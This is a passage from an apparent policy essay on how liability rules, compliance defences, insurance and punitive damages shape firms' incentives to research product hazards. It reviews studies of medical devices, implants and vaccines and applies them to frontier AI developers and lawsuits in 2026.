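Under the most common safeguard, a firm that withholds findings loses the defence. On its own, this rule can discourage research, just as a duty to disclose can. In the example, an immune firm that found the hazard would have to report it and pay for the repair to keep its immunity, so it would again expect to lose 2 by running the test.

A better clause would also remove the defence if the firm failed to examine its own complaints, accident reports and test records. A firm can easily check these, and a court can see whether it did. The law could also make the firm prove that it told the regulator everything relevant. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). A drug maker that says the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for that warning, and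 that the FDA refused. A company that never looked for those reasons will struggle to show this.

The law can also limit the defence to hazards that the required tests were designed to detect. Passing a test for help with biological weapons should not protect a chatbot's developer from a claim that the chatbot encouraged a user's suicide. In the example, the optional test would again be worth 11.2 to the firm, because the hazard it reveals lies outside the defence. The firm and its victims would sometimes dispute which hazards a test covered, so the regulator should state them in advance.

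Required tests also need regular revision. California's law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly but sets no deadlines. The FRONTIER Act requires applicants for an evaluator's licence to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and the government must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. If an evaluator concludes that new information overturns an earlier finding that a developer had reduced its risks enough, it must report this within seven days. A compliance defence could end on the date of such a report, at least for injuries that the developer still had time to prevent.

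If nobody revises the tests, an expiry date on immunity preserves some of the firm's incentive to run optional ones. Suppose the harm in the example would occur evenly over four years and full immunity lasts for one. The firm would then expect to pay three-quarters of the original damages, or 9.9, and the optional test would be worth 7.9. But if the firm could renew its immunity each year by repeating the same tests, the optional test would again be worth zero. Renewal should therefore depend on current tests and on what the firm has learned from the product's use. AI developers may also need to renew after a major update, since one update can change a model more than a drug changes over decades.

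## Harm larger than the firm can pay for

A firm is **judgment-proof** if the damages a court would award exceed its assets and insurance. It can then escape paying the excess even without a statutory defence. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a firm, further harm costs it nothing more. Some harms would bankrupt almost any company. For example, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

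### What research is worth to a firm with limited assets

In the original example, an accident cost 1,000 (in millions of dollars), and research was worth 19.6 to a strictly liable firm that could pay in full. Now suppose the firm has only 500 or 100 left for damages after paying for its precautions. Its expected cost is the cost of its precautions plus the chance of an accident multiplied by the amount it can pay.

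| Care | Assets 500, hazard unknown | Assets 500, mild | Assets 500, severe | Assets 100, hazard unknown | Assets 100, mild | Assets 100, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 2.5 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Medium | 22.8 | 11 | 70 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 22 |
| High | 42.4 | 40.5 | 50 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 42 |

With assets of 500, the firm is in the same position as the earlier firm whose victims collected damages for only half the accidents. Research lowers its expected cost from 22 to 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 12, so research is worth 10 to the firm but 28 to society.

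With assets of 100, low care is cheapest whatever the firm knows. Research leaves the firm's expected cost unchanged at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, so the firm would gain nothing from the research even if someone else paid for it. The same is true of any firm in the example with assets below 125.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a partial offset that the economist Randolph Beard identified. Some of the money a nearly insolvent firm spends on care might otherwise have gone to victims, so care costs the firm less than the amount it spends. In the example, the offset is too small to change the firm's choice. If the firm has 100 in total and spends 10 on medium care, it has 90 left to lose, so its expected cost with a severe hazard is 10 + 0.12 × 90 = 20.8, compared with 20 for low care. The offset is also weaker when accidents are rarer, so it helps least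 with catastrophes.

A firm may have more at stake than its current assets. If bankruptcy would also cost the owners future profits worth 400, a firm with assets of 100 would behave much like one with 500.

### Whether negligence does better

High care makes a firm less likely to pay damages under strict liability, but it can free the firm from paying them under negligence. A firm with limited assets therefore gains more from spending on high care under negligence, and may have more reason to find out what the standard requires. The next table shows the value of research to the firm.

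| Assets | Strict liability | Negligence, true hazard | Negligence, actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 26 | 2 |
| 500 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 280 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Negligence has a small advantage over strict liability here. Suppose a firm with assets of 280 discovers that its hazard is severe. Under strict liability, medium care costs it 43.6 and high care 45.6, so it chooses medium care. Under negligence, high care costs only 40 because a firm that takes high care owes no damages, so it complies by choosing high care.

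At 100, the argument for negligence fails. Complying with the standard for a severe hazard would cost the firm 40, while ignoring the standard would cost 20 in expected damages, so the firm ignores it. Research would not change the firm's conduct. It keeps a value of 0.4 under the actual-knowledge rule only because proof of a mild hazard would make the firm's low care lawful.

Negligence has a clearer advantage in the care taken by a firm that does no research. With assets of 500, such a firm spends 10 on medium care under the actual-knowledge rule, to avoid expected damages of 22, but spends nothing on care under strict liability.

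### Which firms cannot pay

Trout cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that firms with limited assets take less care. The problem is worst for slow-acting harms, because the firm may have closed before anyone sues. Trout also cites evidence that compulsory insurance can improve these firms' conduct.

Trout asked which frontier AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups could not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Trout concluded that insolvency was not the industry's main problem, and that competition and the ease of copying safety research probably distorted its decisions more. That conclusion depends on the $20 billion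 figure, because the harm from a disaster on the scale of the pandemic would exceed the assets of all these companies.

### How insurance can make ignorance attractive

Insurance gives even a firm that could pay all damages a separate reason not to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle study risk-averse firms that can buy full insurance at a fair price. A firm that doesn't know its hazard pays a premium based on the average hazard. If it investigates, it may learn that it belongs in a more expensive class, a possibility they call **classification risk**.

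Suppose precautions against some hazard do little good, and a firm that doesn't investigate the hazard pays 35 for care and insurance. If it investigates, it has an 80% chance of paying 10 and a 20% chance of paying 130, or 34 on average. The study saves 1 on average but risks a bill of 130, so a cautious firm might refuse it even if it were free. Without insurance, staying ignorant wouldn't protect the firm in this way, because it would risk large damages anyway.

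The results with insurance differ by rule:

| Rule | Can research leave the insured firm worse off? |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, if classification risk costs the firm more than research saves |
| Complete negligence (the firm pays for all harm if it skipped the research) | Yes, but research is worth more to the firm than under strict liability |
| Negligence, true hazard | Yes, if the care required after research, plus classification risk, costs more than staying ignorant and insured |
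| Negligence, research duty | No, because the court demands informed care only when research is worthwhile |
| Negligence, actual knowledge | Yes, but insurance makes no difference, because the firm always meets the standard |

Bajtelsmit and Thistle also design an insurance policy that removes the problem under strict liability. Every firm pays the same premium, and a firm that finds a severe hazard and takes high care gets a rebate for the extra cost. In the original example, the premium would be 16 and the rebate 40. A firm would pay 16 overall whatever it found, compared with 35.6 if it did no research. The insurer would have difficulty keeping firms that found a mild hazard, because once a firm could prove this, a rival insurer could offer to cover it for 5.

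This effect depends on how strongly firms dislike risk. A large company with many shareholders usually cares mainly about average cost, so the effect is likely to be stronger for small firms and individual professionals. The same economists also found in earlier work that, under one form of negligence, research keeps a positive value if insurers can't tell who has done it.

### Whether insurers would demand the research

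A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. With assets of 100, it expects to pay 4.4 in damages if it takes low care, while full cover would cost 44. If the law required full cover, the value of research to the firm would depend on how the insurer set the premium. An insurer that observed the firm's research and precautions, and adjusted the premium for both, would restore that value to 19.6. An insurer that charged 44 whatever the firm did would leave it at zero, because the firm would gain nothing by acting on what it found.

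Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurance against cyberattacks has mostly worked in the second way. Insurers assess customers with long questionnaires that miss important details, such as how a company has configured its encryption. They then set most premiums by revenue and industry. An insurer that asked harder questions would risk losing customers to rivals.

Insurers also lacked the data to do better. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, and past attacks didn't predict new ones well. Ransomware surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums in response. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder, because victims may never learn that an attacker used it and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for visible and frequent accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

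There are better precedents. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Trout (2026) gives the example of nuclear power in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and model accidents. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, adds that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously. An insurer could also test an AI model directly, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a reactor.

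Trout's 2025 article argues that insurers are likely to make more of this effort for a few large customers than for many small ones, and that they give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. They also do more if they expect to keep the benefit. If one insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, a competitor can offer those customers a lower premium. A single specialised insurer avoids this problem, especially if it is a **mutual**, an insurer owned by its policyholders.

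Courts applying negligence often compare a firm with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could then limit claims by keeping the industry's standard of care low, so Trout warns that it might have little interest in research that would raise that standard. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for accidents whatever the standard was, so it would gain from preventing them.

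The nuclear case is some evidence that insurers can study rare accidents, but there are few reactors and they change slowly. AI models change much faster, so an insurer would have to repeat its research often.

### Insurers' retreat from AI in 2026

So far, many insurers have prepared to exclude AI from their coverage. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which cites an April report by The Information. A standard exclusion for generative AI has been available for general liability policies since 1 January 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year. Some may not use them. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to.

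When an insurer excludes a risk, a solvent company has more reason to investigate it, because the company now bears the whole risk. If the company is judgment-proof, the exclusion removes the insurer, the only other party that might have insisted on research.

AI developers can buy little insurance. Insurers fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered a **captive**, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive sets money aside, but it isn't independent enough to make its parent run a study the parent doesn't want.

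A few insurers are doing the opposite. Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool that it covers, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their use of AI. These specialised products pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so they may encourage research on ordinary failures but little on catastrophes.

### Compulsory cover and higher capital

Trout proposes that the largest developers carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an independent and financially strong insurer rather than a captive. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The government would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual, or make insurers offer the cover jointly.

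Weil and Arnold (2025) stress that compulsory insurance also needs liability to work. An insurer that will never have to pay for a harm has no reason to study it. But in an abstract that Robinette reproduces, Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability for AI would make many potential victims pay twice for the same protection, once through their own health insurance and again through higher prices that fund the companies' insurance. Strict liability could leave them worse off unless it prevented enough harm.

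A government could instead require firms to hold more capital. If the firm in the example had to keep 1,000 available, research would again be worth 19.6 to it, and no insurer would have to judge its precautions. But the rule would exclude any firm that couldn't raise 1,000, even one with a hazard known to be mild and an expected harm of only 5. It also wouldn't correct the firm's overconfidence.

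Another proposal, described on Oxford Law Blogs, would make frontier developers jointly pay whatever a bankrupt competitor could not. Each would then have a reason to check on the others. American nuclear operators have shared large losses in a similar way since 1975, but Trout notes that they built an effective system for policing one another only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against harms beyond what private insurance can cover and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a survey designed to reward honest answers. The fee would give developers a reason to look for ways to reduce the risk. It would also recreate classification risk, because a developer that discovered a danger it couldn't fix might face a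 higher fee.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that some smaller accidents show a developer took a much larger risk. A court would add punitive damages to the compensation for such an accident, based on the expected harm from the disaster that did not occur.

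Suppose an AI system causes $5 million of damage, and the accident shows that releasing the system carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the disaster would have cost $10 trillion, and the expected harm was $1 billion. If a release this risky always led to one such smaller accident, punitive damages of $1 billion would make the developer pay for the risk.

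A jury would have to estimate that 1-in-10,000 chance after hearing experts for both sides. It would ask how high the developer should have estimated the risk to be when it trained and released the system. The accident would be evidence, but the jury would have to avoid giving it too much weight. Weil accepts that the estimates would be rough and argues that they need only be right on average. The jury would count only harms too large to insure. As Weil understands it, insurance policies currently stop at about $10 billion. Weil would set the threshold low at first and let a developer raise it by showing that it could buy more insurance.

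The scheme could make research valuable even to a developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt. If a study showed how to cut the risk tenfold, the developer would save $900 million in expected damages. But if the study showed that the risk was really 1 in 1,000, and the developer could reduce it only by withdrawing the system, the study would be evidence for damages of $10 billion. The developer would be better off not knowing the risk unless juries could work out what it should have known.

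Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the best way of preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. The jury would then have to estimate that reduction in risk as well as the risk itself.

Existing American law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In the example, that ratio would be 200 to 1.

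Weil also concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few near misses. If only one release in ten led to a smaller accident that victims could sue over, the award would have to be $10 billion to give the same incentive. If only one in a hundred did, it would have to be $100 billion, which the developer might be unable to pay.

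## What studies of product liability and research spending found

So far the arguments for each liability rule have relied mainly on models of how firms would behave. Testing those models requires data on how much firms spent on hazard research before and after a change in liability, both for firms the change affected and for similar firms it did not. If spending rose from 10 to 20 at the affected firms and from 10 to 13 at the others, the change in liability probably accounted for about 7 of the affected firms' increase of 10.

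Companies usually report a single figure for all research and development (R&D), so economists have mostly studied that total, or counted patents and new products. Each of these can fall when hazard research rises. The company in this table is invented, with spending in millions of dollars:

| | Before liability rises | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard research | 10 | 20 |
| Other research and development | 90 | 60 |
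| Total research and development | 100 | 80 |
| New products launched | 4 | 3 |

The company doubled its hazard research, discovered that a planned product was toxic and cancelled it. Anyone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that liability had damaged innovation. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because a firm that redesigns a product with a familiar danger may spend more and obtain patents without looking for any unknown hazard. Patents are an especially poor measure of hazard research, because a study that finds a product toxic doesn't usually produce an invention.

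Counts of new products also leave out what liability prevents. *Tort Law, Deterrence and Innovation*, an early review by Green, described the evidence on liability and technology as sketchy. The review found no systematic data on the benefits of tort law, especially on dangerous products that tort law had kept off the market.

### Liability costs across industries

Economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the best-known early study in 1993. According to *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings overview by economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, the study used data from 1980 to 1984 to compare what large US manufacturers in many industries paid for product liability insurance with how much research they did. Liability raised research intensity by 15% at the average level of liability costs but lowered it at very high levels.

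An earlier study by the same pair, using a different measure of innovation, found a similar rise and fall. Viscusi summarised both studies in 2012 and conceded that cause and effect are hard to separate. Industries with rapid technological change or many patents had higher liability costs relative to their sales. Liability may therefore have influenced research, but research may also have led to liability, since new products can cause new kinds of injury.

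Economists also disagree about what the curve means. Viscusi emphasises the harm at high liability costs and says that neither study supports the textbook view that liability leads to safer products. Galasso and Luo cite the 1993 study as evidence against the claim that liability generally discourages innovation. Their reading better fits the average firm in the data, while Viscusi's warning applies to firms with the highest liability costs. Neither reading shows how much of the extra research went into finding hazards.

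By contrast, *The impact of changing liability standards on new product introduction* used industry-level data and found that both R&D spending and new products declined as producers' liability increased. Unusually, it examined a change in the liability standard itself, not only differences in what firms pay. But data for whole industries can't show whether the firms most exposed to the change were the ones that cut their research.

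### When doctors faced smaller damages

Changes in state law offer a better comparison, because economists can follow both the states that changed their rules and those that didn't. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied laws that limited the liability of doctors and other health care providers. The main reform was a cap on damages for non-financial losses, such as pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo linked each medical device patent to the inventor's state and the year of the application.

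There were about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments where such a cap was in force, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. They attribute this to what they call defensive adoption. Doctors who fear a lawsuit are more willing to buy monitors or diagnostic devices that make accidents less likely, so a cap on damages reduces demand for these devices and the reward for inventing them. The fall was largest in the fields of medicine where doctors were most likely to face a claim, which supports this explanation. The reforms had no apparent effect on the number of inventions of the highest or lowest quality.

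States choose whether to pass these laws, so other differences between the states may explain part of the result. Galasso and Luo's 2016 working paper found that the effect came mostly from inventors in the states that passed the reforms, which is surprising because a device maker can sell anywhere in the country. Perhaps inventors respond mainly to the doctors they work with.

Most of the people whose liability changed in this study were not doing the research. The study therefore supports the earlier argument that a supplier can profit from safety equipment when its customers are liable, but it doesn't show whether a firm investigates its own products more when its own liability rises.

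State comparisons are even less informative about companies that make one decision for the whole country. Eric Helland and co-authors studied this in the market for prescription drugs, using state reforms that shifted liability towards drug companies. As Galasso and Luo summarise the argument, a drug company that must set a uniform price will not change it much for one small state, so higher liability there can increase sales of a potentially harmful drug. The same reasoning applies to research. A company tests a drug once for the whole market, so a change in one state's law may have little effect on its testing, even if the same change nationwide would have a large effect.

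Viscusi reports that Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles fell between 1981 and 2000 in states that adopted certain tort reforms, relative to states that did not. They estimated that the reforms led to 24,000 fewer deaths overall. Viscusi concludes that less liability makes people safer. But a manufacturer would rarely redesign a national product because of one state's reform, so the fall probably has more to do with local conditions, such as the supply of medical care, than with manufacturers' research.

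### Lawsuits against the suppliers of implant materials

The clearest evidence that liability can stop innovation comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its implants began to break apart in patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost the company over $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars.

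DuPont and other large companies stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect on the implant makers by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products had caused the lawsuits. In their 2019 draft, which covers patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents on other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left.

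Some of the fall could reflect implant makers' fear of being sued themselves, or patients' fear of implants, so Galasso and Luo also compared American firms with foreign ones, which faced similar worries but could more easily buy polymers abroad. Implant patents by American firms fell relative to those by foreign firms, which suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause.

A simple model in the same draft explains why the suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Suppose a supplier's material costs nothing to make and implant makers buy a quantity 1 − p at price p. If each unit brings the supplier an expected liability cost of l, its profit is

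(p − l)(1 − p).

The supplier's best price is (1 + l)/2, at which it sells (1 − l)/2. With no liability, it charges 0.5 and sells 0.5. If l is 0.4, it charges 0.7 and sells 0.3. In this model, the market therefore shrinks as liability rises and closes when l reaches 1, because the supplier would need a price of at least 1 to cover its liability and nobody buys at that price. A company like DuPont can then still sell the same material for clothes and cars, so its own innovation hardly falls. Galasso and Luo indeed found no significant fall in polymer patents.

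The model leaves out research, but the earlier method of valuing information suggests that a study would have been worth nothing to DuPont unless it could have reduced the threat of lawsuits enough to make staying in the market worthwhile. Otherwise, DuPont would have left as a precaution whatever the study found, because leaving cost it almost nothing. DuPont was also badly placed to do the research. It had told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgment, because they knew how they would use the material.

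In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries that some of them would have caused.

### Device makers during a lawsuit

A newer study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024; published as Galasso and Luo 2026), looks at companies sued over their own products. It follows 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, combining applications to the FDA with records of mass litigation, in which one federal court handles many similar claims together. The data include more than 215,000 claims against 16 of the firms.

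In years without litigation, firms had a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new device in the product categories where they faced lawsuits at some point. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, that chance was about 40% lower. Other firms selling the same type of device also introduced fewer new products, but their decline was about half as large. The effect did not spread to other types of device, and launches recovered around the second year after litigation ended.

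The firms' patenting did not slow down, although a count of new products alone would suggest a loss of innovation. The firms also became more likely to patent inventions related to safety, and the share of such patents in their total rose during litigation, then returned to its earlier level. Galasso and Luo identified these patents by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure", a method that will miss some inventions and include others by mistake.

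Devices that firms introduced during or after litigation also had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, and a smaller share of their reports involved serious harm. This is limited evidence that the devices were safer, because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, and doctors may have stopped using that type of device on their sickest patients.

One likely reason firms developed safer technology but waited to sell it is that a victim's lawyer can use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Launches stayed low for as long as the litigation lasted, whether that was a few years or more than seven, which suggests that firms were waiting for it to end and not just for engineers to finish the redesign. Liability here seems to have encouraged safety innovation but delayed its benefits to patients.

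The study also gives indirect evidence on whether knowledge of a hazard attracts lawsuits. The FDA normally publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions, but between 1999 and 2019 it let makers of certain devices submit summaries that it kept from the public. This hidden system received 5.8 million reports. Public reports made litigation more likely, while additional hidden reports did not. Companies therefore have some reason to worry that publishing evidence of harm will lead to lawsuits, as the theory of concealment assumes. Galasso and Luo ask whether publication makes firms and doctors less willing to report, but they can't tell from their data.

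### Vaccine trials after a cut in liability

Evidence from vaccines seems to show that protecting firms from lawsuits increases research, the reverse of what we would expect if liability encouraged it. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein examined three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. Compared with diseases that the policies did not affect, each affected disease had about 1.2 more new clinical trials a year. There had been about 0.5 a year beforehand, and Finkelstein describes the increase as 2.5-fold.

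Only one of the three policies changed liability, the compensation fund for injuries from childhood vaccines, which Congress created in 1986 and which took effect in 1988. The other two policies increased demand, by recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all infants and by paying for older people's flu vaccinations. The combined result therefore can't be read as the effect of a cut in liability. Finkelstein's counts for the diseases that the fund covered are more relevant:

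| Vaccine | New trials a year, 1983–1986 | New trials a year, 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Pertussis (whooping cough) | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average for 26 diseases that no policy affected | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Trials of vaccines against pertussis, and against diphtheria and tetanus, increased much more than the average for unaffected diseases, but trials of vaccines against polio, and against measles, mumps and rubella, did not. The two large increases may include some of the same trials, because Finkelstein counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease it covered. The evidence that the fund led to more trials is therefore suggestive and rests on a few diseases.

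A clinical trial tests whether a new vaccine is safe, so it includes some hazard research, but firms run trials mainly to get new products approved. A manufacturer that expects fewer lawsuits may develop more vaccines, and so run more trials, while having less reason to look for rare side effects of the vaccines it already sells. Finkelstein did not measure that follow-up research, and neither did Philipson and colleagues in their study of vaccine prices and safety.

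Finkelstein also found no detectable increase in patents or animal testing, though the data were poorer. The quick increase in human trials suggests that manufacturers already had promising vaccines ready to test. Changes in liability may therefore affect which products a company decides to finish more than they affect its basic research.

### How little of this is hazard research

None of these studies measured what firms spent on toxicity tests or on monitoring products already in use. The study of device makers comes closest to measuring safety work, but its safety patents are mostly for ways to reduce known risks. It uses recall data to check that recalls don't explain the fall in new products, but it doesn't test whether liability makes a company quicker to discover that a recall is needed.

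Studies of product failures pick up even later in the process, after someone has found the hazard. Galasso and Luo cite one study in which a firm's recalls led its rivals to innovate more, and another in which companies that withdrew a drug started more projects while their rivals started fewer. Such studies can show how firms respond once a hazard is known, but not what led them to look for it.

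Safety innovation can also increase without any change in liability. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The New York Times and other media covered this and similar accidents extensively. The FDA found that the manufacturers had broken no rules, and the courts cleared them of liability, because hospitals had set up the scanners incorrectly.

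Even so, patent applications related to radiation safety more than doubled between 2005–2009 and 2010–2015, relative to applications for other radiation imaging technology. The manufacturers also revived a long-shelved method of building images that was slower but could cut the dose by up to 80–90% in some uses. Customers had wanted speed and sharp images, but the accidents made them willing to give up some of both for safety.

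A lawsuit brings publicity as well as the threat of damages, so studies of lawsuits can't easily separate the two effects. Device makers patented more safety technology during litigation, but they may have been responding to damages, to worried customers, or to both. If publicity was the main cause, a rule that changed only damages would have less effect than the increase in patents suggests.

### What the data reveal about the two rules

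Most of these studies compare more liability with less, not negligence with strict liability, so they can't confirm or refute Shavell's result that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about a risk. A few findings do allow a rough separation of the two rules' effects.

The study of doctors gives the clearest evidence on negligence, since malpractice law makes doctors pay for careless treatment. It shows that larger damages under negligence can increase demand for safety technology, but it can't show whether strict liability would have increased demand more.

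Viscusi and Moore found that liability was more closely linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes. Better processes produce fewer faulty units, so process research might have responded more if strict liability for manufacturing defects had been the main influence. The result suggests that design claims, which are closer to negligence, had more influence. It does not suggest that negligence is the better rule, because courts may have awarded more money for bad designs.

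After the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel*, litigation over the devices it protected fell relative to litigation over other high-risk devices, and the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that these lawsuits were more often about manufacturing defects, which a company can fix without redesigning the product. If so, this would mean that claims under strict liability delayed new devices less than claims that resemble negligence. But the remaining lawsuits may also have been smaller or weaker, and the comparison again concerns new products, not research.

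### Why more liability sometimes helps and sometimes hurts

The results conflict less than they appear to. The average firm that Viscusi and Moore studied could afford its liability costs and could reduce them by making better products. Doctors could reduce theirs by buying better equipment. Both responses to greater liability were cheaper than giving up the activity.

DuPont's possible legal costs from jaw implants were thousands of times its revenue from them, and it controlled neither their design nor their use. Its liability was also misplaced, because patients sued DuPont, a supplier, after the company that had designed the implants went bankrupt. Reducing liability in such a case can increase innovation, as it may have done for vaccines, but it would not necessarily have the same effect elsewhere.

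Timing explains another part of the difference. The prospect of lawsuits gives a firm a reason to make its next product safer. Once lawsuits begin, it must pay lawyers and may hold back improvements that could look like an admission of fault. Galasso and Luo argue that ongoing lawsuits can reduce innovation even if the prospect of lawsuits increases it, and that the evidence as a whole does not support the claim that American product liability substantially discourages innovation. That conclusion is reasonable for medical devices, the source of most of the evidence, but less certain for industries whose liability costs are very high relative to their sales.

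### What carries over to AI

Galasso and Luo see a parallel between implants and AI. In both industries, large companies supply general-purpose inputs to many small firms that could go bankrupt after an accident, and the risks are hard to predict. Suppose courts made a frontier developer pay whenever a start-up built a medical chatbot on its model, harmed a patient and went bankrupt. The developer might ban medical uses instead of studying their risks, as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers.

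The parallel is weaker for dangers in the model itself. DuPont could give up implants at almost no cost, but a company that sells little except AI models can't leave the market so easily, so it has more reason to look for the hazard. The company is also better able than DuPont to find it, because it can test its own model and observe much of what customers do when they use the model through its servers.

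The study of doctors suggests that making users liable could also lead them to fund some AI safety work. If a hospital had to compensate patients for its AI system's mistakes, it might buy independent evaluations or software that catches errors. This would work best for frequent mistakes that the hospital can recognise. It would have little reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

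Device makers' reluctance to launch safer products during litigation could do more harm if AI developers shared it. A developer can correct a model within weeks, while a mass lawsuit can last seven years. If the developer's lawyers feared that a correction would become evidence against the earlier version, users could face a known danger for much longer than the fix would take. But a developer that replaces its models every few months may be unable to wait for a lawsuit to end.

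The sizes of the effects don't carry over to AI. Most of them come from an industry where the FDA reviews the riskiest products before sale and collects reports of injuries afterwards, so firms must do some hazard research whatever the liability rule. Patents may also be a worse measure of research in AI, where a company can publish a safety method or keep it secret instead of patenting it. And insurance costs and lawsuits mostly reflect kinds of injury that have already happened, while the largest harms people fear from AI have not happened yet.

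For a better test, developers would need to report their spending on evaluations separately from other research, preferably by type of hazard. Economists could then compare that spending before and after a change such as the new European directive, which extends strict liability to software. They would also need a comparison group of developers that the change did not affect, which may be hard to find because the leading companies sell the same models almost everywhere.

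## Whether strict liability would lead frontier AI developers to fund alignment research

No frontier AI developer has operated under a general rule of strict liability, so there is no record of how one would affect their research. The likely effect depends on what current law encourages, why developers already do safety research, and which research would reduce the damages they expect to pay.

### The law in late 2026

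Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. Product liability may also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, so victims' lawyers often plead both. In a suit against xAI, described in Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*, a woman alleges that the company's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She claims negligence as well as strict liability for defective design, manufacture and warnings. Florida's attorney general also pleaded both negligence and strict liability in a June 2026 suit against OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

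A court could also apply strict liability by classing frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that courts rarely add to the list of such activities and usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once a product has left its control. Courts also ask whether the activity is uncommon. Weil argues that training frontier models clearly is, because it takes so much computing power, but Ramakrishnan expects it to become more common as more companies learn to build dangerous models. Weil thinks the harder question is whether a serious risk remains even when developers take reasonable care.

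On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance because they endanger the public, and it wants the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges unfair competition and seeks civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). It is not claiming damages for an injured victim. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

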